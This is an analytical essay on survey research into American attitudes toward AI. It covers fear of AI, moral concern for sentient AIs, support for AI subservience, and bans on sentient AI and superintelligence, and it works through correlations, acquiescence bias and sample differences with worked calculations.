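The negative correlation between the two groups of attitudes worries the AIMS researchers. In the supplement, Pauketat and colleagues write that public attention to AI risks may be necessary but could make people care less about AIs. If people keep portraying AIs as villains, they may deny moral standing to machines that deserve it, which could lead to widespread suffering and conflict between humans and AIs. In their report on the main 2023 wave, Pauketat and colleagues compare this danger to the treatment of farmed animals. People acknowledge that these animals can feel but don't give them the protection that this would seem to require.

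They write that every wave of AIMS suggests a link between rising caution and falling moral consideration. The 2021 evidence for this is weak. Caution and moral consideration did not correlate in that wave, and the only signs of a link were in two forecasts about an imagined future with many sentient AIs. More cautious people expected AI welfare to be a less important issue and advocacy for AI rights to be less necessary. A person could expect this without caring less about AIs, for instance because they think humans will treat AIs well.

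The changes between 2021 and 2023 are not much stronger evidence that fear of AI displaces concern for it. Perceived threat rose, but support for respecting and protecting sentient AIs fell only by amounts that could be due to chance. Moral concern for specific kinds of AI did not fall, and for animal-like companion robots it rose significantly. If fear generally displaced concern, it should have reduced concern for these machines too.

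Hoes and Gilardi's results show that people can become more worried about one danger without caring less about others, which fits the general level of worry that Clearer Thinking found. But these worries are all about harm from AI. Sympathy for AI may be different, because fear of a machine can be a reason to withhold sympathy from it, while fear of extinction is no reason to ignore job losses.

The evidence against distraction is also about individuals, not institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi leave open how extinction warnings affect political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. The same gap exists for AI welfare. A foundation could spend its whole AI budget on preventing extinction even if all its staff also cared about suffering machines.

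The Corion experiments come closest to testing the trade-off. Descriptions of an autonomous Corion made people see both more harm in AI and more reason to treat it well, so greater fear does not have to come with less concern. Fear might still have reduced concern somewhat, if autonomy also gave people a reason to respect AI that outweighed this effect. To test this, researchers would have to increase fear without changing the AI's apparent mental capacities, perhaps by showing people extinction headlines and then asking how humans should treat AIs.

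People who encounter more stories about AI don't seem to be more hostile to it. In 2021, they showed more moral consideration for sentient AIs. In the supplement, science fiction fans were more concerned than others about the treatment of AIs, although science fiction often casts AIs as villains. Bullock and colleagues combined exposure to AI stories and direct use of AI into one measure, which correlated at −0.11 with perceived risk and −0.12 with support for bans. These correlations are weak, and people who like robots may seek out more stories about them.

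## Why support for AI subservience follows a different pattern

People who fear AI tend to support banning it and to care less about how it is treated. Support for subservience doesn't fit this pattern. Most Americans think AI should serve humans, and this view is a poor predictor of whether someone fears AI or sympathises with it.

### How many people want subservient AI

Pauketat and colleagues report that in 2021, 80.1% of people with an opinion agreed that robots/AIs should be subservient to humans. 69.2% thought AI might harm future generations, and 57.7% supported the ban on sentient AI. Since 14.2% of respondents had no opinion on subservience, about 69% of the whole sample agreed with it (0.801 × 0.858).

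People can want AI to serve and still oppose abusing it. In the same survey, 81.6% agreed that sentient AIs deserve protection from people who would enjoy hurting them. This share and the share supporting AI subservience are so large that, even allowing for the undecided, more than a third of all respondents must have held both views.

Pauketat and colleagues treat the high support for subservience as a reason to trust the survey. Respondents who only wanted to look kind would be unlikely to say that machines should be subservient. But people who tend to agree with any statement would have agreed with this one too, so the result doesn't rule out acquiescence.

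Support for AI subservience probably changed little by spring 2023. Pauketat and colleagues do not list it among the significant changes between the two main waves, and a shift as large as the eight-point rise in fear of personal harm would almost certainly have been significant.

### The link with fear in 2021 and 2023

In 2021, people who saw AI as more threatening were more likely to want it to be subservient. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people may want to control AI because they fear it will change society, lower the moral status of humans or threaten human existence.

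The 2023 supplement did not clearly confirm this. Pauketat and colleagues write that support for subservience was "not clearly related" to either the risk or the morality group of attitudes. They suspect it reflects a little-studied belief that humans should control AIs and rank above them socially and morally.

The two findings are compatible if the link with fear is real but weak. In a sample worth 942 unweighted respondents, as in 2021, a correlation counts as significant once it exceeds about

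1.96 / √942 ≈ 0.06.

A correlation of 0.1 would have been statistically significant in 2021, even though fear would have explained only 1% of the variation in support for subservience. In the supplement, a researcher could reasonably have called the same correlation unclear. For comparison, the typical correlation between one statement about risk and one ban was about 0.46.

The indexes also differ, because the risk group in the supplement includes the AI Risk index, which is higher for people who doubt that humanity can control powerful AI. Someone who wants AI to be subservient may also be confident that it will be, which lowers their score. Support for subservience could therefore rise with fear of harm but not with AI Risk scores.

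The questionnaire may have strengthened the link in 2021. It placed the subservience statement in the same section as the three statements about harm, so some respondents would have considered subservience just after thinking about dangerous machines.

### Limited variation

The correlations may be weak because nearly everyone agrees. If all respondents gave the same answer, their answers could not correlate with anything.

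Suppose that 48 of 100 people expect extinction and 80 want subservience. Even if all 48 also want subservience, so do 32 people who don't expect extinction. With answers reduced to agree or disagree, the highest possible correlation is

√((0.48 × 0.20) / (0.52 × 0.80)) ≈ 0.48.

For extinction belief and the sentience ban, which had 69.5% support in the supplement, the same calculation gives a maximum correlation of 0.64. High agreement therefore limits the correlation with subservience more, but a clear correlation is still possible. The real answers also vary more than in this example, because people who agree can choose "somewhat agree", "agree" or "strongly agree".

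Support for protecting AIs from malicious people was also widespread in the 2021 survey, but Pauketat and colleagues found that it rose with every other measure of moral consideration. Their index averaged responses to three statements, including the one about people who enjoy hurting sentient AIs (81.6% agreed) and one about vindictive punishment (75.8%). Broad agreement alone is therefore unlikely to explain why support for subservience follows a different pattern, though averaging three responses made the index more precise than a single answer.

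### Measurement error

The survey measures support for AI subservience with only one statement, so it can't average out the noise in a person's answers across several statements. A respondent may click the wrong box, or choose "somewhat agree" when "agree" would have fitted just as well.

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences between people. Random error reduces a correlation by a factor that depends on the reliability of both measures:

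observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other).

Bullock and colleagues' perceived-risk index has an estimated reliability of 0.88. Suppose that the subservience statement has a reliability of 0.50, so half of the variation in its answers is noise. A true correlation of 0.30 would then appear as

0.30 × √(0.88 × 0.50) ≈ 0.20.

If subservience had an index as reliable as the one for risk, the observed correlation would be 0.26. Noise could therefore make a moderate link look noticeably weaker, but a correlation of 0.20 would still be easy to detect among 1,099 people. To push it below 0.06, the reliability of the subservience statement would have to be less than

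(0.06 / 0.30)² / 0.88 ≈ 0.05.

That would make the answers almost pure noise, which is hard to believe when four out of five people with an opinion agree. Measurement error is a better explanation if the true correlation is small. A true correlation of 0.10 would appear as about 0.07, close to the smallest correlation the supplement could detect.

The reliability of 0.50 is only a guess. Researchers cannot calculate Cronbach's alpha for a single statement, but they could estimate its reliability by asking the same people twice, a few weeks apart, and comparing the answers. The AIMS waves do not allow this comparison because each uses a new sample.

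The supplement shows that a single statement can reveal a pattern. Support for a "bill of rights" for sentient AIs, also measured by one statement, rose with the morality indexes and fell with the risk indexes. Pauketat and colleagues also found that people who think reality matches science fiction tend to trust AI more and, to a lesser extent, see more risk in it. The subservience measure may be noisier than either of these, but its reliance on a single statement is not enough to explain the result.

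### One statement with several meanings

Respondents could interpret the statement that robots/AIs should be subservient in at least three ways, each of which relates differently to fear and moral concern.

| What a respondent may mean by agreeing | Expected relation to fear of AI | Expected relation to moral concern |
|---|---|---|
| Humans must be able to control AI and switch it off | Rises with fear | Little or none |
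| AI is an ordinary tool, like a dishwasher | Falls with fear, because a tool seems harmless | Little or none, unless the tool might feel |
| Humans matter more than machines | May rise with fear of losing human status | Falls with concern |

Opposite relations can cancel out. Suppose that half of respondents think of safe control, and that among them the correlation between fear and support for subservience is 0.30. The other half think of tools, and among them it is −0.30. If the two halves have the same averages and spreads, the correlation in the whole sample is

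0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × (−0.30) = 0.

With a 60–40 split it would be 0.06, which the supplement could barely detect.

For this to happen, some fearful people have to reject subservience. If fear did not affect the views of people who think of AI as a tool, the overall correlation would be 0.15, and the researchers would probably have detected it. Some may reject servile AI because they want no AI at all. Others may think that servitude makes machines dangerous, as in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, where oppressed robots revolt and wipe out humanity. Nobody knows whether enough Americans think this way to cancel out those whose fear makes them want control.

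Acquiescence could also hide a negative link with moral concern. Someone who agrees with everything will agree both that AIs should be subservient and that they deserve respect. Suppose this habit has a standard deviation of half a point, and the answers on subservience and the AI Treatment index have standard deviations of 1.7 and 1.5. The habit would then add about

0.5² / (1.7 × 1.5) ≈ 0.10

to their correlation. A real correlation of about −0.10 would look like no relation at all. The same habit would make a link with fear look stronger, so it cannot explain why that link is unclear.

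Of these explanations, the statement's ambiguity fits the results best. It can explain a correlation near zero even if many people have strong and consistent views, while limited variation and noise would only weaken the correlation. But this is an inference from the wording, and researchers have not tested it directly.

The 2021 survey answers, which Pauketat and colleagues have made public, allow a partial test. Respondents also said whether "artificial beings always count for less than humans" morally, and whether humans have the right to use them however they want. Support for subservience should correlate strongly with agreement with the first statement if it comes mainly from ranking AIs below humans morally, and more with perceived threat if it comes mainly from wanting to control them.

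A better test would replace the subservience statement with separate statements about control, use as a tool and moral rank. The Sentience Institute ran another wave and another supplement in 2025, so a future survey could include these statements. If agreement with the control statement rose with fear and agreement with the rank statement fell with moral concern, the single AIMS statement would have masked two ordinary patterns by combining them.

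### Expecting AI to be exploited

People's views on whether AI should serve humans may differ from their expectations about whether it will. Pauketat and colleagues asked the 2,401 respondents to the main waves of 2021 and 2023 to imagine a world in which sentient AIs were widespread, and to rate six forecasts from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much").

Of the six forecasts, respondents on average rated the use of sentient AIs in scientific and medical research as most likely, followed by labour exploitation, and cruelty as least likely. The table also gives standardised coefficients from regressions that controlled for age, politics, religion and other traits. Support for bans covers the three bans in the AI Caution index, and mind perception is how far people think current AIs can feel and reason.

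| Forecast | Mean | Perceived threat | Support for bans | Mind perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People use sentient AIs as research subjects | 3.43 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.21* |
| People exploit them for labour | 3.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.15* |
| It is important to reduce the share who are unhappy | 3.05 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.20* |
| Their welfare is an important social issue | 2.94 | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.20* |
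| Advocacy for their rights is necessary | 2.93 | −0.06* | −0.03 | 0.18* |
| People treat them cruelly | 2.79 | 0.05* | 0.05* | 0.14* |

*\* statistically significant after correction for the number of tests*

Neither perceived threat nor support for bans predicted whether people expected labour exploitation or research use. People who felt more threatened or supported bans more strongly expected slightly more cruelty, and those who felt more threatened also saw slightly less need for advocacy. Someone at the top of the seven-point threat scale would rate future cruelty only about a quarter of a point higher than an otherwise similar person at the bottom.

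Without the controls, perceived threat and support for bans are practically uncorrelated with expected cruelty (−0.01 and 0.00). The small positive coefficients appear because people who fear AI tend to see less mind in it, and people who see less mind expect less cruelty. When the regression controls for views of AI's mind, people who fear AI more expect slightly more cruelty.

Pauketat and colleagues suggest that supporters of bans may recognise that creating sentient machines could lead to cruelty. This would fit Metzinger's argument, but the coefficient is 0.05, so this recognition can account for only a small part of the support for bans.

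Mind perception was a much better predictor, as were the tendency to see human traits in machines and the belief that artificial beings can have spirits. Part of this may come from how people use sliders. Respondents gave their forecasts and ratings of AI's mind on sliding scales, but answered the statements about threat and bans by choosing from a list. Someone who habitually drags sliders to the right would score high on both mind perception and all six forecasts.

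The people who expected exploitation seem unlikely to welcome it. They were more often liberal and non-religious, and they attributed more mind to current AI. Expecting exploitation also correlated at 0.49 with thinking that advocacy for AI rights would be necessary. Respondents' habits in using sliders may inflate that correlation, but it suggests that many were warning about exploitation rather than hoping for it.

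The word "exploited" implies that something is wrong. An owner who sees a robot as a tool, like a dishwasher, might want it to work all night and deny that this is exploitation. That person would agree with subservience but give the exploitation forecast a low score. An advocate for AI rights might reject subservience and give the forecast a high score.

Expecting AI to be subservient could still help make it so. Pauketat and colleagues worry that people with this expectation may write it into law, and that the law may then strengthen the social norm. Laws that denied moral status to every future AI would be hard to reverse, even if some systems turned out to deserve it.

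### Labour without consent

Many people who want AI to serve humans also seem to oppose forcing sentient AIs to work. In the 2023 main wave, 47.9% of those with an opinion supported banning the use of sentient AIs for labour without their consent. If support for subservience was still about 80%, at least 28% of people with an opinion on both statements agreed with both.

Supporting both AI subservience and the labour ban is not necessarily contradictory, because the subservience statement covers all robots and AIs, while the ban covers only sentient ones. A person can want today's software to be obedient and still object to forcing a machine with feelings to work. The combination would be harder to defend if someone had sentient machines in mind both times, because a machine that is allowed to refuse work is not very subservient.

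The 52.1% who did not support the labour ban may not all approve of forced labour. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that some people may not think "consent" applies to AI. Some respondents may have found it as absurd to ask whether a robot consents to work, even one described as sentient, as to ask whether a toaster consents to making toast.

### Philosophical arguments about AI servants

Joanna Bryson, whose work inspired the subservience statement, defended AI servitude in her 2010 essay *Robots Should Be Slaves*. She argues that robots are property that people design, own and direct, and that a robot can be a servant without being a person. She does not argue that people may enslave beings who deserve better.

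Bryson's main concern is for humans. People who treat robots as companions or moral equals may give them time, money and affection that other people need. Manufacturers and owners may also blame a robot for harm they caused. Bryson called robots slaves to make it clear that the humans who build and use them remain responsible.

Bryson's argument works best for machines that feel nothing. If a robot could suffer, owning it would raise the same questions as owning an animal or even a person. She answers that people choose what to build, and should not build robots to which they would have moral obligations. Her defense of subservience therefore depends partly on ruling out the machines for which it would be most troubling.

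In a 2015 paper defending AI rights, Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that an AI with the same psychological and social traits as a human would deserve the same moral consideration, whatever it is made of. They add that its makers might owe it more than they owe a human stranger, because they created it and shaped its character, much as parents have special duties to their children.

One way to avoid a conflict would be to build an AI that loves to serve and would work without coercion or pay. Schwitzgebel and Garza object to this in a 2020 paper on designing AI with self-respect and freedom. They argue that if a machine has the moral standing of a human, its makers should not design it to value its own life and interests less than its owner's convenience. They also argue that it should be able to recognise its own worth and question the values its makers gave it.

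The philosopher Steve Petersen has defended willing robot servants. Nobody chooses their first desires, since genes and upbringing shape what humans want. A robot designed to enjoy doing laundry gets what it wants when it does so, and it might never have existed without that design, so on this view its makers have not taken anything from it.

Whether it is wrong to create a robot that wants to serve depends largely on whether satisfying a desire can excuse the way someone created it. Most people would condemn parents who raised a child to want only a life of service, even if the child grew up happy. Petersen can reply that such parents suppress other desires the child would have had, while the robot never had any others. Schwitzgebel and Garza can answer that it is wrong to make an equal that believes it is inferior, even if doing so suppresses nothing.

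These philosophers disagree less about present-day machines. A person could accept Bryson's view of robot vacuum cleaners and Schwitzgebel and Garza's view of a future machine with a human-like mind. That person would have to give one answer for both kinds of machine when asked whether "robots/AIs" should be subservient.

### Wanting AI to serve and banning sentience

Someone who wants AI to serve people could support a ban on sentient AI so that it can keep serving them. If machines never feel anything, their owners can switch them off, sell them or work them nonstop without wronging anyone. This follows from Bryson's advice about which robots to build. A more fearful person might support the ban because a machine that dislikes its work has a reason to rebel.

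Others could oppose the ban because they think an AI with feelings would be a better servant. A care robot that could feel distress might understand a frightened patient better than one that only recognised the signs of fear. An owner who agreed with Petersen could also argue that a happy servant is better than an unfeeling one, since its happiness would be good in itself.

For many people, the ban may have nothing to do with subservience. In 2023, 23.8% of respondents said that AI could never be sentient. If they are right, a ban would not deprive them of any useful machines, and they could support it as a harmless precaution or reject it as a waste of time.

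Supporters of subservience have such different reasons that their views on the ban could easily average out to no clear pattern. Yet many people hold both views simply because both are popular. In 2021, 80.1% supported subservience and 57.7% supported the ban, so at least 38% of people with an opinion on both supported both. If the views were unrelated, the figure would be 46% (0.801 × 0.577), and four in five supporters of the ban would also want AI to be subservient.

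## How the sample and the wording change the answers: the 2024 double survey

Survey percentages depend on who answers and how the question is worded. In November and December 2024, the AIMS team gave the third main wave to two groups at once to test the effect of the sample. Pauketat and colleagues recruited 1,099 American adults through Ipsos and other broad survey panels, as in earlier waves, and 1,510 from Prolific, the platform they had used for the Corion experiments. They published the comparison in February 2026.

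The ban on sentient AI had 66% support in the panel sample and 57% on Prolific. After weighting, the samples are worth 1,023 and 1,269 unweighted respondents, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap larger than

1.96 × √(0.66 × 0.34 / 1,023 + 0.57 × 0.43 / 1,269) ≈ 0.04,

or four points. Both figures are majorities of people with an opinion. If 16.9% had no opinion on the ban, as in 2021, support among all respondents would be about 55% in the panel sample and 47% on Prolific.

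The samples differed significantly on 82% of the survey's questions. The table gives unweighted averages for six indexes. It also gives each gap in standard deviations, calculated from the published weighted regressions.

| Index | Panel sample | Prolific | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind perception in current AIs | 45.6 | 40.6 | 0.22 |
| Moral concern for AIs | 2.94 | 2.51 | 0.45 |
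| Treatment of sentient AIs | 3.98 | 3.79 | 0.14 |
| Activism for sentient AIs | 3.81 | 3.58 | 0.16 |
| Support for the three bans | 4.82 | 4.51 | 0.17 |
| Perceived threat | 4.72 | 4.47 | 0.17 |

Most of these gaps are small and are statistically significant mainly because the samples are large. But even a small gap can change the apparent trend. The Prolific figure alone would suggest that support for the ban had not changed since 2021, when it was 57.7%. The panel samples suggest a steady rise, from 57.7% to 61.5% to 66%. They are the fairer comparison because the team recruited from similar panels each time. The eight-point rise is also about twice what chance would explain. Pauketat and colleagues still advise caution about the trends. Changing the source of respondents moved the figure by nine points, so a gradual change in who joins the panels could account for some of the rise.

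Another survey wave could help settle this. Pauketat (2026) reports in *2025 End of Year Summary* that the team ran one in 2025, along with a new supplement, but gives no results from either.

### Demographics explain little of the gap

The panel sample closely matched the census on age, sex, race or ethnicity, region, education and income. Prolific's "Representative Sample" option sets quotas for fewer traits, which do not include education or income. Only 0.7% of the Prolific sample had not finished high school, compared with 10.4% of the panel sample. Prolific respondents also had lower incomes, leaned more liberal and were less religious (36% were atheist, agnostic or had no religion, compared with 22% of the panel sample). They were also more familiar with AI, and 64% said they had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the panel sample.

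Pauketat and colleagues tested whether these differences explained the gaps in attitudes. They used the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, a method that economists developed to study pay gaps. It estimates how far apart two groups would be if they differed only in their measured traits. The contribution of each trait is

difference in the trait × strength of the trait's link with the attitude.

For example, Prolific users scored about 0.4 points higher on exposure to AI. If each extra point of exposure goes with 0.17 points less support for bans, exposure accounts for 0.4 × 0.17 ≈ 0.07 points of the 0.31-point gap in support. This is about 22%, which matches the published share.

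Exposure was the exception. Together, the traits in the analysis explained only 7.6% of the gap on bans and 4.3% of the gap on moral concern. For the other four indexes the share was negative, which means that Prolific users' traits suggested they should score higher than the panel sample, but they scored lower. For example, based on their traits, they should have felt about 0.10 points more threatened by AI than the panel sample, but they felt 0.25 points less threatened.

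People who were often exposed to AI tended to feel less threatened by it, while those who had had particular experiences, such as talking to a robot or seeing someone abuse one, tended to feel more threatened. But in an April 2023 poll by YouGov, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them.

Researchers therefore can't turn a Prolific sample into a national one by giving more weight to conservatives or removing people who know a lot about AI. Most of the gap comes from something the survey did not measure. Results from experiments on Prolific may not hold nationally either. Pauketat and colleagues give the example of an advocacy message that persuades a Prolific sample with unusually many vegetarians and non-religious people but fails to persuade the general public.

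### Agreeing out of habit

Prolific users were less afraid of AI and also less sympathetic to it. This is odd because in the 2023 supplement, people who feared AI less tended to care more about its treatment. One explanation is that panel members agree more readily than Prolific users with any statement, whether it presents AI as a threat or as a victim. This would raise their scores for both fear and sympathy.

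A habit of agreeing with statements can't fully explain the difference between the samples, because Prolific users were more likely than panel members to answer "yes" when asked whether AI could ever be sentient (41% against 35%). A direct test would use the 2021 questionnaire's statement that artificial beings always count for less than humans. If panel members agreed more than Prolific users with both that statement and statements about respecting AI, habit would be the likely reason. The team has made the data from both samples public.

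Acquiescence varies between sources of respondents. In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) asked people whether claims about election news were true or false. Each person saw either a claim or its opposite, chosen at random. Without acquiescence, the share who accept a claim should equal the share who reject its opposite. The share who accepted the claim was higher by an average of 11.7 points on Lucid, an online survey platform, and 4.9 points on Bovitz, a panel known for better responses.

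The supplement's two opposite statements on regulation that slows AI development produce a gap of 7.7 points. On the seven-point scale, support averaged 4.90 and opposition 3.40. These averages would add up to 8 if everyone had answered consistently, but they add up to 8.30, so acquiescence (the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says) raised each by about 0.15 points.

Roughly half of such a gap comes from inflated agreement with the original statement. If agreement with the extinction and ban statements was inflated as much as agreement with the claims on Lucid, each percentage would be about six points too high. Extinction belief would fall from 47.9% to 42%, and support for the ban from 69.5% to 64%. The gap would have to be about 39 points to remove the majority for the ban, and researchers have found gaps that large only on a few obscure factual questions. The ban would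 therefore probably keep its majority among people with an opinion after a correction for acquiescence, but "about half" is a generous description of extinction belief.

The supplement's attention check would not have caught habitual agreement. The researchers hid an instruction to answer "Agree" in a sentence about the history of robots, so anyone clicking "Agree" all the way down the page would have passed. Cruz and colleagues found that attention checks alone do not solve the problem. On Lucid, people who claimed to have a postgraduate degree seemed especially prone to acquiescence, even among respondents who passed every check. They attribute this pattern, which was absent on Bovitz, to inattentive and dishonest respondents.

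The supplement contains a better filter. Pauketat and colleagues asked people whether they had heard of various AI companies and systems, and three of the names were decoys, such as "Talos Systems". An analyst could remove everyone who claimed to recognise a decoy and see whether belief that AI may cause human extinction, support for the ban and the link between them all shrink.

For future surveys, Cruz and colleagues recommend giving people a choice between two opposing statements, or showing each statement to a random half of the sample. For the ban, the choice could be whether governments should prohibit or allow the development of sentient AI.

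### Wording and support for a pause

No one has published an experiment on the wording of the sentience ban, but pollsters have asked about pausing AI development in several ways. They did so in the months after March 2023, when more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on some large AI systems.

| Poll in 2023 | How the question presented the pause | Support | Opposition |
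|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, early April | Quotes the signatories' fears | 69% | 13% |
| Pauketat and colleagues, May to July | Same wording | 69.1% | |
| Pauketat and colleagues, May to July | Quotes critics on the benefits of AI | 65.9% | |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Same wording as in early April | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Quotes both sides | 60% | 20% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Gives no arguments | 57% | 22% |

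In the AIMS supplement, replacing the supporters' argument with the critics' argument reduced support by only 3.2 points. Pauketat and colleagues do not mention splitting the sample at random, so the same people apparently answered both questions. Some may have repeated their first answer to avoid contradicting themselves, which would make the effect of the wording look smaller than it is.

YouGov's second poll did assign the three versions at random and also found little difference between them. But only about 330 people saw each version, so the poll could not reliably detect differences smaller than about seven points. The largest change in YouGov's results was between two polls that used the same wording. The original question had 69% support in early April and 61% about a week later. YouGov notes that the first poll was taken soon after the letter's release. The second poll also used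 a different sample and asked the questions in a different order.

Two other polls found less support. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 2,444 Prolific users in April 2023 and also quoted both sides. It estimated that 51% of Americans supported a pause and 25% opposed it. Another 20% were neutral, an option that may attract people who would otherwise lean slightly one way. Among those who took a side, 67% supported the pause, compared with 75% in YouGov's version with both arguments.

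Some of the remaining difference may come from the use of Prolific. Rethink Priorities adjusted its results to match the population's demographics, but the 2024 double survey suggests that such adjustments do not remove the gap between Prolific and other panels.

In the other poll, 49% supported a "legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research" and 25% opposed it. AI Impacts, a research group that compared several of these polls, notes that the organisation behind this one, the AI Policy Institute, advocates caution about AI. Support was still lower than in the other polls. Mentioning the law may remind people that a pause restricts someone, whereas the open letter only requested a pause. The AIMS statement on sentient AI calls for a ban but doesn't mention penalties, inspections or lost benefits. A version that mentioned these might get less support.

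### How many people expect extinction?

Answers about extinction depend much more on the wording.

| Question | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| AI is likely to cause human extinction (AIMS supplement, people with an opinion who agree) | 47.9% |
| AI is at least somewhat likely to end humanity (YouGov) | 44% |
| Extinction from AI within 50 years is at least moderately likely (Rethink Priorities) | 22% |
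| Extinction from AI within 10 years is at least moderately likely (Rethink Priorities) | 9% |
| AI is the most likely cause of extinction on a list (Rethink Priorities) | 4% |

The figures are about half as high when the question sets a limit of 50 years. These lower figures also come from Prolific, where people see less danger in AI, and from a question with different answer options, including "slightly likely". But the increase from 9% to 22% comes from a single poll, so the time limit evidently matters.

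AI is also only one of many things that people say are likely to destroy humanity. In YouGov's second poll, 70% said this of nuclear weapons, 67% of world war and 62% of an act of God. Before naming any cause, YouGov asked in the same poll about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Yet 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it, which is inconsistent, because anyone worried about one cause of extinction should be at least as worried about extinction itself. Naming a cause seems to make the danger easier to imagine, and the AIMS statement names AI.

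When asked YouGov's question about AI ending the human race, 51.5% of respondents were concerned in the AIMS supplement, compared with 46% in YouGov's first poll. YouGov had surveyed 20,810 people, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. News may have played a part, since the supplement ran after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. But if concern did rise that summer, it had fallen by November, when 43% were concerned, according to YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023). The choice of panel or the supplement's other questions may explain the gap.

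In its second April poll, YouGov tested whether other questions had influenced answers about extinction. Critics had complained that the first poll mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity" before asking about extinction. The second poll moved the pause question to the end, placed AI among eight other causes of extinction and let people say that it was impossible for AI to end humanity. One in ten chose that answer, and concern was still 46%. This suggests that the order of questions mattered little, although YouGov made several changes at once and their effects could have cancelled each other out.

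### A questionnaire centred on danger

The supplement contained far more questions about danger than either YouGov poll. Pauketat and colleagues put most of the moral concern questions after the safety questions, partly to keep them from influencing the safety answers. They took no similar step to keep thoughts of danger from influencing support for bans, which may be why support for the sentience ban was eight points higher in the supplement than in the 2023 main wave.

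Such an influence could raise both extinction belief and support for the ban, but it would strengthen the correlation between them only if some people reacted more than others. Suppose that extinction belief and support for the ban had nothing to do with each other, and that the questionnaire moved half of the respondents up by one point on both. That would add 0.25 to the covariance, and with the standard deviations of 2.03 and 1.91 in the supplement, the correlation would be

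0.25 / (2.03 × 1.91) ≈ 0.06.

A reaction to the questionnaire that shifted answers by two points would produce a correlation of 0.26. The typical correlation between agreeing with a risk statement and supporting a ban was about 0.46, so even a strong reaction could account for only part of it. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, could also account for only part of it.

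The link also appears in surveys with other formats. In the Rethink Priorities poll, people who thought extinction within 50 years was more likely were also more likely to support a pause. The poll asked how likely extinction was and whether people supported or opposed the pause, so a habit of agreeing with statements cannot easily explain the result. The link with support for regulating AI was weaker and not robust. The Corion experiments also found a clear correlation between perceived harm and support for bans among Prolific participants. The direction of the link therefore stayed the same when the sample and wording changed, although the percentages differed.

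### Opinions formed on the spot

Few Americans had probably thought about a global ban on machine sentience before pollsters asked them about it. People often answer such questions anyway. In the 1970s, the political scientist George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of Cincinnati about the "Public Affairs Act", which did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion. Fewer did when interviewers first asked whether they had an opinion. How to treat "don't know" answers was already a standard topic when Kalton and Schuman reviewed research on survey wording in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (1982). In the 2021 AIMS survey, only about one person in six chose "no opinion" on the sentience ban.

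Rethink Priorities warns that its questions may have produced "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot. It also found that 72% of Americans worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives. Someone can sincerely agree that AI might end humanity without thinking about it again after the survey.

Answers that people make up on the spot are not necessarily random. Someone who has never thought about sentient machines may dislike the idea at once, for reasons that would also affect how they vote or react to a news story. Purely random answers would pull agreement towards 50% and could not produce the strong links between fearing AI and supporting bans. The majority support for the ban therefore probably reflects a real first reaction, though people might change their minds after hearing about the downsides.

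First reactions can matter in politics. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* cites evidence that public opinion affects policymaking and Supreme Court decisions, and warns of a backlash if AI policy seems too lenient or too extreme. Politicians also read headline percentages, whether or not respondents thought for long about their answers. A legislator considering a ban on sentient AI could learn from the surveys that few voters are likely to object at first, but not whether voters would still support the ban if a company opposed it and promised better medicine.

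Researchers disagree about how much restriction on AI the public would support. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* interprets the majorities for bans as a sign that people may be more open to disruptive measures than many assume. Rethink Priorities expects the public to welcome well-designed regulation but sees little mass appeal in more extreme positions, partly because more people in its poll expected AI to do good than harm (48% against 31%). The AIMS team asked about bans directly, while Rethink Priorities inferred its view from a general lack of worry, so the AIMS figures are better evidence of what people will agree to. The Rethink Priorities poll is better evidence of how many people would campaign for a ban or change their vote over it, and it suggests that the number is small.

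## Polls on banning superintelligence compared with banning sentient AI

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence and released a national poll on the subject. Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Most warnings about extinction concern AI of this kind, and such AI would not have to be sentient. If people distinguish intelligence from sentience, belief that AI may cause human extinction should predict support for banning superintelligence better than it predicts support for banning sentient AI.

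### The statement and its two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition that lasts until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". It sets no end date and does not specify who would judge whether these conditions are met. More than 71,000 people have signed it. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'* (Nolan, 2025) names some of the unlikely group who signed first.

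One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, denies that the proposal is a ban "in the usual sense". In the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), he calls it a demand for adequate safety measures. That description is fair if researchers can eventually show that superintelligence is safe, but the prohibition is permanent if they never can. The AIMS ban on sentient AI has no such conditions, and Metzinger's moratorium has a provisional end date instead.

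The statement's preamble lists its signatories' concerns, including economic obsolescence, loss of freedom and control, threats to national security and human extinction. These are all harms to humans, so someone who worries mainly that machines might suffer has no particular reason to sign.

### The poll released with the statement

The polling firm surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, before the statement appeared. It reached them through text messages and an online panel, and weighted their answers to match the population. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives a margin of error of 2.2 points.

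Bryson Gillette gave respondents long descriptions, whereas the AIMS team left "artificial general intelligence" undefined. Bryson Gillette described "expert-level AI" as autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman AI" as systems that far exceed the best human performance at virtually all of those tasks. Respondents also read that many researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or weeks, that proponents expect enormous benefits, and that critics warn of extreme risks.

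They then rated reasons for and against each technology, and said how companies should develop it, if at all.

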